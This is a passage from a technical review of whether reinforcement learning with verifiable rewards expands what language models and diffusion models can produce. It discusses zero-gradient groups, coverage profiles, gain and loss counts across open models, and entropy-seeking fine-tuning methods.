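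*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for questions on which nearly every group fails. The question from the earlier example, with a success rate of 0.00001, is well inside it. With groups of 16, about one group in 6,250 contains a correct answer, and a training run that returns to the question 80 times has a 1.3% chance of sampling one. The ideal update would raise the success rate to 0.18, but the training samples almost never contain a correct answer to reinforce.

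Groups without a gradient are common. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) examined 800 groups of four answers from a run that trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In 69% of the groups, all four answers had the same reward. Most of these groups probably had four right answers, because the problems are easy, so the 69% figure is a poor measure of how many questions were too hard to learn from.

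*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) looked only at problems on which every sample failed. The share of such problems had a correlation of −0.86 with relative performance across training checkpoints. This correlation doesn't show that missing gradients caused the poor performance, since a weaker model fails on more problems anyway.

Several methods are designed to get around the barrier. DAPO, as *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes it, discards groups in which every response gets the same reward and replaces them with new samples. This keeps those groups from wasting part of a training batch, but the model still learns nothing from a question it always fails.

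*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* instead gives every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, so a group in which every answer is wrong still lowers the probability of those answers. The paper proves that, on average, these groups push the model towards a higher pass@G. But their average gradient is proportional to the gradient of the success rate, which is close to zero in a softmax model when the success rate is 0.00001. Most of the probability taken from the sampled wrong answers goes to other wrong answers.

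A third approach supplies information that the base model's samples lack. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model part of a reference solution to continue from, and longer parts generally raise the success rate. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) puts guidance from a teacher model in the prompt. If a model trained in either way later solves new questions without this help, its support has expanded, but the expansion can't be attributed to rewards alone.

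### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculated how many reward queries (answers submitted to the verifier) training needs on each side of this barrier. Their theorems, first published in March 2026, rest on strong assumptions:

- Each question has exactly one correct response of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$, and only an exact match earns a reward.
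- The model scores possible next tokens with a linear function of fixed features, so training changes only the equivalent of a last layer.
- Some setting of that layer scores each correct next token above all others by a margin of at least $\gamma$, provided the earlier tokens are correct. The weights have length one and the features at most one.

A question counts as on-support if the base model's probability $\alpha$ of the correct response is at worst polynomially small in $N$. It is off-support if the base model does little better than uniform guessing, which succeeds with probability $k^{-N}$. For on-support questions, a variant of policy gradient reaches an expected error of $\varepsilon$ with a number of reward queries of order

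$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Take $N = 20$, $k = 10$, $\gamma = 0.04$ and a target error of 1%. If the base model gives the correct response a probability of 0.01, the formula gives 125,000 queries. If it guesses uniformly, the formula gives about $6 \times 10^{22}$.

The number of queries training needs to reach a given average error over all questions depends on the likelihood quantile, a cutoff that the base model's probability of the correct response exceeds on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the questions. Suppose this probability is 0.01 on 95% of questions and $k^{-N}$ on the other 5%. Training can then reach an average error of 10% with relatively few queries, but going much below 5% takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with $N$. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no learner with access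 to the base model and these rewards can do substantially better in the worst case.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it shows that some sets of questions and features are this hard but not how much training on solvable questions helps a real model with unsolvable ones. Real questions also have many passing answers, so the natural counterpart of $\alpha$ is the verified-success probability instead of the probability of one text.

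In the paper's experiment with a linear model, correct answers that started with a likelihood near zero stayed there under rewards for the final outcome. Process rewards, which mark each token as right or wrong as the model writes it, raised their likelihood. The model then has to find only one correct token at a time, which takes about $Nk = 200$ tries instead of $k^N = 10^{20}$. The total in the example is then roughly 190,000 queries.

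*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) distinguishes the number of rewards needed from the number of samples needed. In its setting, the reward is in effect a linear function of known features, so even a poor answer gives information about better ones, and a modest number of rewards is enough. In the worst case, however, the number of samples that must be drawn from the model is at least of the order of the largest factor by which the optimal policy multiplies any output's probability. For the ideal update with $\beta = 10$ and $c = 0.00001$, that factor is 18,000. Under further assumptions, exploring token by token can reduce the number of samples needed as well.

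### The coverage profile

For a pair of models, one can measure directly how much of one model's output the other would struggle to produce. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the coverage profile of a model $\hat\pi$ for a target distribution $\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \geq N\right]$$

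averaged over prompts $x$. Despite the name, it is the share of the target's outputs that $\hat\pi$ covers *badly*, so lower is better. If 5% of a fine-tuned model's samples are at least a million times less probable under the base model, the base model's coverage profile at $N = 10^6$ is 0.05.

The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, while the coverage profile describes its upper tail. The average does limit the tail:

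$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) \leq \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)}{\ln N - 1 + 1/N}$$

In the earlier example, where fine-tuning raised one output's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred, the KL divergence was 0.151 nats. At $N = 10^6$, the bound is 1.2% and the true share is 1%. For long outputs, the bound is usually useless. A shift of 0.1 nats per token over 1,000 tokens gives a KL divergence of 100 nats, and the bound stays above 100% until $N$ exceeds $10^{43}$.

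The coverage profile also bounds how well repeated sampling can work. If $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ is 0.02, then drawing 922 answers and keeping the best one does at most three percentage points worse than the target policy. Conversely, if $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$ is large, there is always some task on which the best of $N$ samples falls short of the target policy by at least $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}/2$.

### Lower cross-entropy with worse coverage

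To show that cross-entropy and coverage can move in opposite directions, Chen, Huang and colleagues trained a small transformer to find paths through graphs. Each graph has a start, a target and eight layers of four numbered nodes between them. In six of the layers, only one node leads onwards. In each of the other two, one even and one odd node lead onwards, so the graph has four valid paths.

The training data contains one of these paths for each graph. In 90% of the graphs, the path takes the even node in even layers and the odd node in odd layers. In the other 10%, it does the opposite. Each graph contains enough information to tell which rule applies, but working it out is too hard for the model.

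The model first trained on an equal mixture of three kinds of graph, including one where the path is random, and then on the 90/10 mixture. The KL divergence from the data fell throughout the second stage, but the coverage profile improved at first and then got worse as the model lost the rarer kind of path. The best checkpoint for repeated sampling came in the middle of this stage, when the model handled both kinds of path about equally well.

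To see why, take a simplified case where the model can't distinguish the two kinds of graph and divides all its probability between the two candidate paths.

| Probability of common path | Probability of rare path | Cross-entropy (nats) | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.325 | 96.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.470 | 91.0% |

The 90/10 split has the lowest cross-entropy because it matches the data, but it produces the rare path less often than a 50/50 split does. The 99/1 split also has a lower cross-entropy than the 50/50 split.

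This training used examples, not rewards, so it shows only that a path can lose probability through shared parameters. Rewards could suppress the rare path more strongly. Cross-entropy protects that path to some extent because it grows without limit as the path's probability approaches zero. But without a KL penalty, the average reward is highest when the model always takes the common path.

Average cross-entropy is therefore unreliable for detecting either losses or gains. When the fine-tuned model scores the base model's samples, a small improvement on common outputs can hide the near-disappearance of rare ones. The average also depends on length. In a second experiment, with 8, 16 or 24 layers, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to the number of layers, while the coverage profile hardly changed. A small group of graphs that the model couldn't learn added more to the KL divergence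 with each extra layer but stayed the same small share of the data.

The better measure is the coverage profile at several values of $N$, such as 10, 1,000 and a million, using samples from the fine-tuned model to show expansion and samples from the base model to show shrinkage. Both models give a probability for any text. This avoids the problem with using real training data as the target, where the profile can't be computed exactly because the data's true probabilities are unknown.

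The profile is also sensitive to wording, like any comparison of texts. Chen, Huang and colleagues suggest a version that compares the probabilities of final answers, summed over all the reasoning that leads to them. This version is never higher than the profile for full texts, but a model doesn't output these sums directly, so they have to be estimated by repeated sampling.

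## What support measurements of language models have found

Most counts so far show that RLVR makes a language model much more reliable on questions its base model could already solve, but that the model loses more solvable questions than it gains. Some expansion occurs, and it is largest when training includes solutions from a stronger model.

### The opening positions

In 2025, Yue and colleagues argued that RLVR adds no reasoning that the base model can't already produce. Their base models overtook the RL-trained ones at hundreds of samples per question. According to Shan Yang's summary of their counts, with up to 1,024 samples on AIME 2024 and MATH500, only 0% to 1% of the problems were solved by the RL-trained model but not by the base model.

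Liu, Diao and colleagues took the opposite position with ProRL. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time, on logic puzzles as well as mathematics. They periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, so that the KL penalty would not keep the model close to its starting point. According to Wu and colleagues, they argued that RLVR fails to expand a model mainly in domains where the base model is already well trained, and that it can add a great deal elsewhere.

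### Retention across six pairs of models

Wu and colleagues compared six RLVR models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with their base models on both kinds of task, using 4,096 or 8,192 samples per mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 for most other questions. The fine-tuned models solved between 93% and 99% of the questions their base models solved. At most 2% of the questions they solved were ones their base models had not.

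ProRL-v2 gained more questions outside mathematics than in it, as its developers' argument predicts, but its base model had also failed more questions outside mathematics. ProRL-v2 also lost more outside mathematics, where it kept 90% of its base model's successes, compared with 96% in mathematics.

Some of these losses may be questions that the base model had solved only by guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, 2,048 attempts give a model many chances to guess correctly. The first version of ProRL failed on 26 of the 101 SimpleQA questions its base model had solved, and solved three that the base model had not.

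The two 14-billion-parameter models kept 99% of their base models' successes, a higher share than the smaller models kept. This is weak evidence that size helps a model keep those successes, because Wu and colleagues drew half as many samples for the larger models and left out a coding benchmark. The training recipe does matter, though. AceReason-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B share a base model that solved 648 olympiad problems. AceReason lost six of these and gained four others, while Skywork lost 31 and gained none.

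### Puzzles on which the answer depends on the budget

Reasoning Gym is a collection of programs that generate puzzles, and ProRL trained on puzzles from it. The table shows the share of questions that the base model and ProRL each solved with one sample and with the largest number of samples Wu and colleagues report.

| Task | Base, one sample | ProRL, one sample | Largest budget | Base | ProRL |
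|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, hard set | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Number grids (arc_1d) | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| Moving boxes (boxnet) | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Counting animals' legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
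| Powers of numbers | 47% | 62% | 1,024 | 100% | 90% |

On the graph-colouring task with 20 vertices, most of the apparent expansion at 256 samples disappears by 4,096. The box-moving task is better evidence for expansion, because ProRL's lead grows from 11.6 percentage points at 256 samples to 14.7 at 16,384.

Wu and colleagues suggest that such gains may come from combining skills the base model already has. For example, if a colouring requires 20 correct choices in a row, a model that gets each one right 70% of the time solves the puzzle about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises that rate to 98%, the model succeeds in about two attempts in three. An ordinary sampling budget would then probably be too small to solve the puzzle before training but enough afterwards, even though the model has learned no new kind of step. Wu and colleagues also suggest that RLVR may teach a model to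 follow the required answer format more reliably, although they counted these gains after correcting for many format errors.

The last points on some of the curves may be unreliable. On the number grids, ProRL's score rises by 0.1 points between 512 and 1,024 samples, then by 10.2 points between 1,024 and 2,048. If each question has a fixed success rate, doubling the samples can add at most twice what the previous doubling added, apart from noise. Several other curves jump at a similar point, so the results for the largest sample counts may come from separate runs or a different calculation. It is therefore risky to infer from a curve's shape that the base model would soon catch up.

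The three tasks at the bottom of the table show shrinkage, but the evidence varies in strength. The percentages for counting legs imply about 50 questions, so ProRL's deficit is five questions, which could be chance. For powers of numbers, the deficit is ten questions out of about 100, too many to be chance. ProRL's score on that task is exactly the same from eight samples to 1,024, so it evidently makes the same error every time on the same questions. The curve doesn't show whether the error is in the calculation or in how it writes the number.

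### More uncertain tokens and fewer answers

ProRL became less predictable token by token, but its final answers became less varied. Across five mathematics benchmarks, with 32 samples per question, its entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52 nats, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Its accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, which explains at least part of the fall in answer entropy.

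Other models don't follow the same pattern. Token entropy and answer entropy both fell in the two AceReason models and in Skywork. Skywork has lower token entropy than AceReason-7B (0.16 compared with 0.23) but slightly higher answer entropy (0.54 compared with 0.50). Keeping token entropy high during training therefore may not keep a model's answers varied, and it didn't prevent the losses in ProRL's case.

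### Training on solutions compared with training on rewards

The comparisons so far use models from different developers, who changed many things at once. In a more controlled experiment, Wu and colleagues started from one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and trained one version with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions and another with DAPO, an RLVR method. Both versions were trained on the same dataset, DeepMath-103K. They then drew 256 samples per question.

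| Benchmark | Supervised: gained | Supervised: lost | DAPO: gained | DAPO: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AMC 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| MATH500 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Minerva | 28 | 18 | 12 | 34 |
| Olympiad | 49 | 25 | 25 | 61 |
| Total | 97 | 46 | 45 | 110 |

On a sixth benchmark, AIME 2024, the supervised model gained four questions and lost four, while DAPO had a net gain of one. The supervised model had no net loss on any of the six benchmarks, while DAPO had a net loss on four. Both totals are too uneven to be due to chance.

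On Minerva, DAPO solves 40.8% of the questions with one sample, compared with 36.0% for the supervised model. The supervised model catches up at 16 samples, and at 256 it leads by 66.9% to 55.2%.

This is among the best evidence that the losses come from reward training rather than from further training in general. But it covers only one run of each method, and the supervised model had more to learn from because it saw complete solutions.

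### Longer training

Wu and colleagues found that longer training made results worse in a 300-step DAPO run on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, ProRL's base model. This is evidence against the explanation that models fail to expand because developers stop training too early. Between steps 30 and 300, the number of olympiad problems lost grew from 22 to 61, and the number gained shrank from 13 to five. The share solved with 256 samples fell from 88.0% before training to 79.7% at the end.

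They also report that the model's support temporarily expanded on AIME 2025 and Minerva in the middle of training. But the net gain peaked at one question on each benchmark, which is no evidence of expansion.

ProRL uses several techniques to keep long training stable, and its losses grew much less. With the extra training between its first and second versions, gains rose from 36 to 48 questions and losses from 163 to 175, an increase of 12 each. Across 16 models with known training lengths, Shan Yang found almost no relationship between the number of training steps and the number of newly solved problems (rank correlation 0.13).

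### Expansion rates on MATH-Beyond

MATH-Beyond gives fine-tuned models more room to expand, because it tests them only on problems their base models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report these rates:

| Fine-tuned model | Training | Problems the base model failed | Share now solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | RLVR | 115 | 5% |
| ProRL-v1 | RLVR | 115 | 8% |
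| ProRL-v2 | RLVR | 115 | 10% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | RLVR | 99 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 66% |

An unchanged model can also solve some of the problems it failed before when sampled again, so the RLVR rates may reflect little real expansion. The distilled models' rates are much harder to explain by resampling.

The comparison between the two methods isn't fair, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge. One reason is that the RLVR models started from base models that had already been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so those base models already had the gains that the Qwen3 models show here. The table is therefore better evidence that distillation can expand a model's support than that RLVR can't.

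Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that Skywork did better than the other RLVR models because its developers trained it at a higher temperature and adjusted the entropy during training. This is plausible, but Skywork also has a larger base model, and no experiment separates the effect of model size from that of the training method. Skywork's 21 newly solved problems don't contradict its net loss in the counts by Wu and colleagues, since MATH-Beyond's expansion rate doesn't include losses.

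### A little help from a teacher

If reward training stalls on questions where every sample fails, a few worked solutions might be enough to start it again. The researchers behind *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) tested this on five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, in three rounds. In each round they did the following:

1. They drew 256 samples per training problem, with three random seeds, to find the problems at the edge of the model's reach.
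2. A teacher model wrote structured solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the model trained briefly on them.
3. The model then trained with GRPO on a range of problems chosen to suit its current level.

The average share of problems solved with 256 samples on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had failed. The published totals imply that they also failed 38 problems that the base models had solved, so there were about six gains for each loss, while in ordinary RLVR losses outnumber gains.

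These counts are inconsistent, however. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the paper lists 86 problems that the base model failed, but its percentages correspond to only 53. The net gain for this model is 48 problems by the first count and 11 by the second.

Some base models also have suspiciously low scores. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, solves 15% of MATH500 with one sample, while Shan Yang found that five smaller reasoning models were right on 85% to 91% of the MATH500 answers they finished. The most likely explanation is that a token limit cut off many of the base model's answers, but the paper doesn't state its limit. Ordinary RLVR also appears to produce a large expansion in Qwen3-8B, one of the models with low scores, raising it from 12% to 37% on AIME 2025, a larger gain than the curriculum produces.

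The results for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are more convincing because these models usually write shorter answers. With the curriculum, Llama's score on MATH500 at 256 samples rose from 73.6% to 88.0%, while ordinary RLVR lowered it to 55.4%. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain the teacher's solutions would have produced without the reward training.

### Rewriting expert solutions in the model's own style

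Training on a stronger model's solutions can also make a model worse. In *Finetuning with Sampling*, Karan, Chen and Du (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning on expert solutions to hard mathematics problems lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 31.5% to 24.3%. They attribute such failures to training text that differs too much from what the model would write.

Their remedy is to rewrite each expert solution until the base model assigns it a higher probability. The procedure cuts the current version at a random point and has the base model continue from there, with the expert solution in its prompt. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours text the base model would probably write *without* the expert solution in its prompt. After many repetitions, the solution reads like the base model's own writing but still reaches the right answer.

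With this method, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 49.5% on the hard mathematics problems, compared with 45.7% with GRPO. On a set of chemistry problems with expert solutions from GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 34.3% to 66.0%. Its average score on five tests of abilities it already had fell only from 59.7% to 58.6%, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 52.0%.

These are single-sample scores, so they don't show expansion. To test for expansion, Karan and colleagues compared pass@k curves for another model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on the chemistry problems. The fine-tuned model's pass@k stayed well above its base model's up to the largest $k$ tested. On some problems that the base model never solved, the fine-tuned model succeeded in up to 67.2% of its attempts.

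Some of the chemistry questions are multiple choice, so a model can raise its pass@k by varying its choice, but varied guessing can't produce a success rate of 67% on a question with several options. The 67.2% and another reported figure of 53.1% correspond to 43 and 34 successes in 64 attempts. If the base model also had 64 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 4.6%, so it may have been able to solve these problems occasionally, though they certainly became far easier after fine-tuning.

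The training texts in this experiment had low cross-entropy under the base model by design, and the model still learned to solve problems it had never solved before. Low cross-entropy therefore does not rule out gains on new problems, because their solutions can be typical of the base model's output.

### A setting where every step is visible

In all these experiments, nobody knows exactly what the base model had learned before fine-tuning. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) removed this uncertainty by training a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language.

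The language has rules that expand one letter into a string, such as $b \to \mathrm{dff}$. The model first trained on long chains of single rule applications, in both directions. During reward training, it received a long string and had to reduce it to the single letter it came from. The reward depended only on the final letter and the format, not on whether the intermediate steps were valid.

The model could write at most 256 tokens. At difficulty 1, the ordinary step-by-step solution fits within this limit. Each higher level adds a step, so from level 2 onwards the model has to find a shortcut. Reward training covered levels 1 to 3, and the test went up to level 5.

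With 1,024 samples, the base model solved 62.5% of the problems at level 1, 19% at level 2, 6% at level 3, and none at levels 4 and 5. After reward training, the model could reliably solve problems at the hardest levels within 16 samples.

The researchers could see how the model did this because they could check every step against the rules. Early in training, the model mostly became more reliable at applying single rules. Later it began to merge several steps into one. For example, given rules that reduce "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a", it learned to replace "bae" with "a" directly. These merged steps became common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. The model then reused them on other problems.

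Fine-tuning only on the model's own successful attempts didn't work as well. The model improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it developed many invalid shortcuts. An attempt can reach the right letter despite an invalid step, and this method trains the model to reproduce the whole attempt. GRPO also compares successes with failures on the same problem, so a step that appears more often in the failures becomes less likely.

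Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in a real language model. After GRPO training on simplifying logic circuits, Qwen3-4B could find compressed solutions within 16 samples that it had rarely found in 1,024 samples before training. It also applied these shortcuts to new variables and to one type of circuit that had never required them in training.

This is the clearest evidence that rewards alone can produce new procedures, and it shows that training on problems a model can solve can enable it to solve ones it previously could not. However, there were only 16 test problems at each level, and the harder problems are hard because of the token limit, so a base model with a higher limit might solve them by the ordinary method. The merged steps are new behaviour either way, but whether the problems count as newly solvable depends on the limit.

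### Finishing, reliability and reach

Shan Yang examined how token limits affected 20 released RLVR models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All started from "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Each model answered every problem in MATH500 and a set of 300 physics problems eight times. A harder set of 671 physics problems and a set of 276 recent competition problems served as checks.

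The study splits each change in pass@1 into finishing (completing more answers within the token limit), reliability (getting a larger share of finished answers right) and reach. Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 54%. Finishing accounts for $(0.9-0.6) \times 0.6 = 18$ points of the gain and reliability for $0.6 \times (0.6-0.5) = 6$ points.

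*Reach* covers problems that the base model finished eight times and got wrong every time. It is the fine-tuned model's average score on those problems, counted over the whole test set, minus the base model's score on the problems that the fine-tuned model got wrong every time. The calculation of finishing and reliability leaves out the first group of problems and adjusts for the second to avoid double counting.

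With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. The base models could often solve the same problems with a higher token limit. On problems where the fine-tuned models had done better at 4,000 tokens, they scored 0.68 and their base models scored 0.44, but the base models scored 0.80 with 64,000 tokens.

The results differ at the token limit each developer used in training. In 16 of the 20 pairs, the base model already finished at least 93% of its physics answers within that limit. Reliability rose in all 16, by 3.2 percentage points on average, while finishing added only 0.2 points.

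Reach was small everywhere. It averaged 0.3 percentage points on the physics problems, and no model exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four sets:

| Problem set | Range of net reach, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Physics, models up to 4B | −0.7 to 0.7 |
| Physics, four of the five models from 7B up | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| Harder physics | −0.6 to 1.8 |
| Competition mathematics | −0.2 to 2.1 |
| MATH500 | −0.3 to 0.5 |

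Eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, since they only rule out success rates above 31% (at 95% confidence). This makes it easy for fine-tuned models to show reach, so the small figures are more striking. But reach is a difference, so real gains and losses can cancel out.

Yang checked whether the gains were real on 144 physics problems that only the RLVR model had solved. The retest described earlier covered 121 of them, and the base models still failed 34. Of those 34, 22 no longer counted as gains when both models tried again, and nine differed only in the form of the answer, which left three. Yang read the other 23 problems, without more attempts by the base model, and counted two more as real. So five of the 144 gains held up, including two from ProRL-v2.

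The definition of reach excludes problems that the base model never got right if it left even one of its eight answers unfinished. Any gain on these problems counts as finishing or reliability instead. They account for about a tenth of the gain in most models and about a third in those whose base models often hit the token limit. Even with 64,000 tokens, the base models solved fewer than half of those that the RLVR models had solved. Counting these problems as unsolved would raise ProRL-v2's reach to 6.7 points at its 8,000-token limit, by far the largest figure in the study.

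### Whether the steps themselves are new

A fine-tuned model might solve a problem with a step that its base model never writes. To look for such steps, Yang had language models compare 143 pairs of unlabeled solutions, each made up of a correct one from the RLVR model and a wrong one from its base model. In 80 pairs they found a step that appeared only in the RLVR solution, and in 71 they found a step that appeared only in the base solution.

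A person then reviewed a random sample of 50 pairs and confirmed ten of the new steps in the RLVR solutions. Nine of the ten also appeared in other samples from the base model. With only ten cases, the true share could be from about 55% to nearly 100%. A larger automatic search on the physics problems had similar results, finding 49 of 60 RLVR steps in the base models' other samples and 52 of 62 base steps in the RLVR models' samples.

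Another check covered problems that the base model solved in one to four of eight attempts. The base model's samples contained all 26 decisive steps. This is limited evidence, because the base model had already solved these problems and so must have had some way past the difficulty. The stronger evidence is that its wrong answers also contained the step in 17 of the 26 cases, but went wrong afterwards. On problems that the base model never got right but sometimes left unfinished, its samples contained the decisive step in 56 of 57 cases.

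These findings fit the idea that RLVR mostly teaches a model to combine familiar steps. They don't rule out expansion at the level of whole questions, because a base model may regularly write each of 20 necessary steps but almost never write all 20 in one answer.

### Why the studies disagree

Differences in sampling budget explain much of the dispute. On the leg-counting task, ProRL does better than its base model with up to 64 samples, but worse from 256 samples on. A study that stops at 64 samples therefore misses the loss that appears when sampling continues to 1,024.

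A tight **token limit** favours whichever model finishes in fewer tokens, so Yang recommends comparing models at or above the limit used in training.

**The choice of tasks** affects how much a model can gain. Mathematics benchmarks leave little room for improvement at thousands of samples, while puzzles leave more. ProRL shows its clearest gains on puzzles, but it trained on the same kinds of puzzle, so those gains may not extend to unfamiliar tasks.

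Outside data probably explains the largest differences. Support expands most with distillation, supervised fine-tuning, and reward training with a teacher's solutions, all of which train the model on successful solutions that it might never have sampled itself.

Outside help doesn't always work. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems it almost never solved and supplied the missing physical setup in five ways, including hints and a teacher's full solutions. Four of the methods could be evaluated, and none did clearly better than ordinary reward training on new problems. The teacher's solutions lowered the score by 0.05. In mathematics, by contrast, curriculum training with a few teacher solutions appeared to work well. The physics run was short, at no more than 60 updates, and Yang measured average scores instead of success within 256 samples. Nobody has tested whether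 these differences explain the contrasting results.

In the physics run, repeated training on 60 hard problems raised the success rate on them from 10% to 28%, but had no effect on 293 other hard problems. In the artificial language, shortcuts learned on some problems did carry over to harder ones. The artificial problems may share a small set of reusable shortcuts while the physics problems don't, or the physics run may have been too short.

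### Small open models and frontier models

Nearly all of these results come from open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, many of them based on Qwen. The largest pair in Yang's study has 32 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues counted gains and losses only for models with up to 14 billion. None of the six studies described in detail here measures a frontier model.

Larger models may gain more. Four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters had a higher net reach in physics than any smaller model. But part of this difference came from the form of the answers. The net reach of the 32-billion-parameter pair fell from 1.3 percentage points to 0.4 when a more lenient judge graded the answers.

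Measuring a frontier model would require the version from just before reward training, which developers rarely release. It would also require harder questions, because a strong base model would solve almost all of the benchmarks used here within a few thousand samples, leaving little for reward training to add.

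## Measuring and producing expansion in diffusion and flow models

A molecule generator usually isn't given questions, so its successes can't be sorted by question as a language model's can. It produces molecules, and the verifier checks whether each one could exist.

It is also very easy to leave the base model's support in a continuous space. Placing atoms at random produces a structure that the base model almost never generates, but the structure is worthless. The base model covers only the valid designs that its training data contained. A useful measurement therefore has to count new kinds of output among the valid samples and report what share of all samples is valid.

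A group at ETH Zurich published three methods for expanding the support of diffusion and flow models, in June 2025, February 2026 and June 2026. In this section, $\alpha$ is the weight of the KL penalty, so a large $\alpha$ keeps the fine-tuned model close to its base model.

### Spreading out inside the base model's range

The method from June 2025, S-MEME, looks for the highest-entropy distribution within the base model's support. Each round rewards outputs that are improbable under the current model $p$:

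$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[-\ln p(x)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

The best $\pi$ is proportional to $p^{\,1-1/\alpha}$. Suppose the model spreads 90% of its probability evenly over one half of its range and 10% evenly over the other. With $\alpha = 2$ the split becomes 75% to 25%, and with $\alpha = 1$ it becomes even. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it goes past even to 10% and 90%, which has the same entropy as the original split.

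The density $p(x)$ is hard to estimate, but fine-tuning only needs the gradient of the reward, $-\ln p(x)$. This gradient is the negative of the score, which diffusion models already learn in order to remove noise. Each round therefore fine-tunes the current model using its negated score as the reward gradient, and the next round starts from the resulting model.

De Santi and colleagues prove that a single round with $\alpha = 1$ is enough if the score and the optimization are exact. With errors, the rounds still converge if the errors fade and the step sizes shrink suitably. The general convergence rate is of order $1/\ln\ln k$ after $k$ rounds. This falls only about threefold between ten rounds and a million, so it guarantees little about the three or four rounds in the experiments. The results also require noise with truncated tails, because no uniform distribution exists on an unbounded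 support.

The main experiment fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the prompt "A creative architecture." No verifier exists for this prompt, so the 2025 study used three proxies. FID fits a normal distribution to the features of each set of images and measures the distance between the two distributions. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. Cross-entropy measures how unlikely the new images are, on average, under the normal distribution fitted to the base model's images.

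| | Base | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID from base | 0 | 10.25 | 9.83 | 19.15 |
| Cross-entropy (nats) | −1,916 | 565 | 483 | 844 |
| CLIP score | 22.27 | 20.79 | 20.88 | 19.86 |

The images moved away from the base model's images and matched the prompt slightly less well. That shift alone doesn't show expansion, because a model that had collapsed onto one unusual building would also produce images far from the base model's.

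The cross-entropy is weaker evidence than it looks, because sampling alone could explain most of the reported rises of 2,400 to 2,760 nats. Each normal distribution was fitted to 3,000 images, and the features that FID normally uses have 2,048 dimensions. If the features were normally distributed, a fresh set of 3,000 images from the unchanged base model would have a cross-entropy about 2,200 nats higher than the set used for the fit.

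A separate run used the Vendi score, which is roughly the effective number of distinct outputs. It is calculated as the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix. For example, a set of four images made up of two identical pairs scores 2 if the pairs have nothing in common. With 300 images, the score rose from 1.53 to 1.70 after the first round and fell to 1.63 after the second.

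The Vendi score can rise a lot without any new kind of output. Suppose a model produces ten unrelated kinds of output, one 91% of the time and the others 1% each. Its score is 1.6. If it produced the same ten kinds in equal shares, its score would be 10. If it then added ten new kinds that together made up 1% of its output, the score would rise only to 10.6.

### Flow Expander

Low-density regions are also where the base model is the worst guide to validity, because it saw little data there. Flow Expander, the method from February 2026, therefore adds a verifier. The uniform target it uses with a strong verifier wouldn't work with a weak one, because it would spread samples over all the invalid designs that the verifier misses. The version for weak verifiers therefore keeps a KL penalty towards the base model $q$:

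$$\max_\pi \; H(\pi) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) \quad \text{with } \pi \text{ only on accepted outputs}$$

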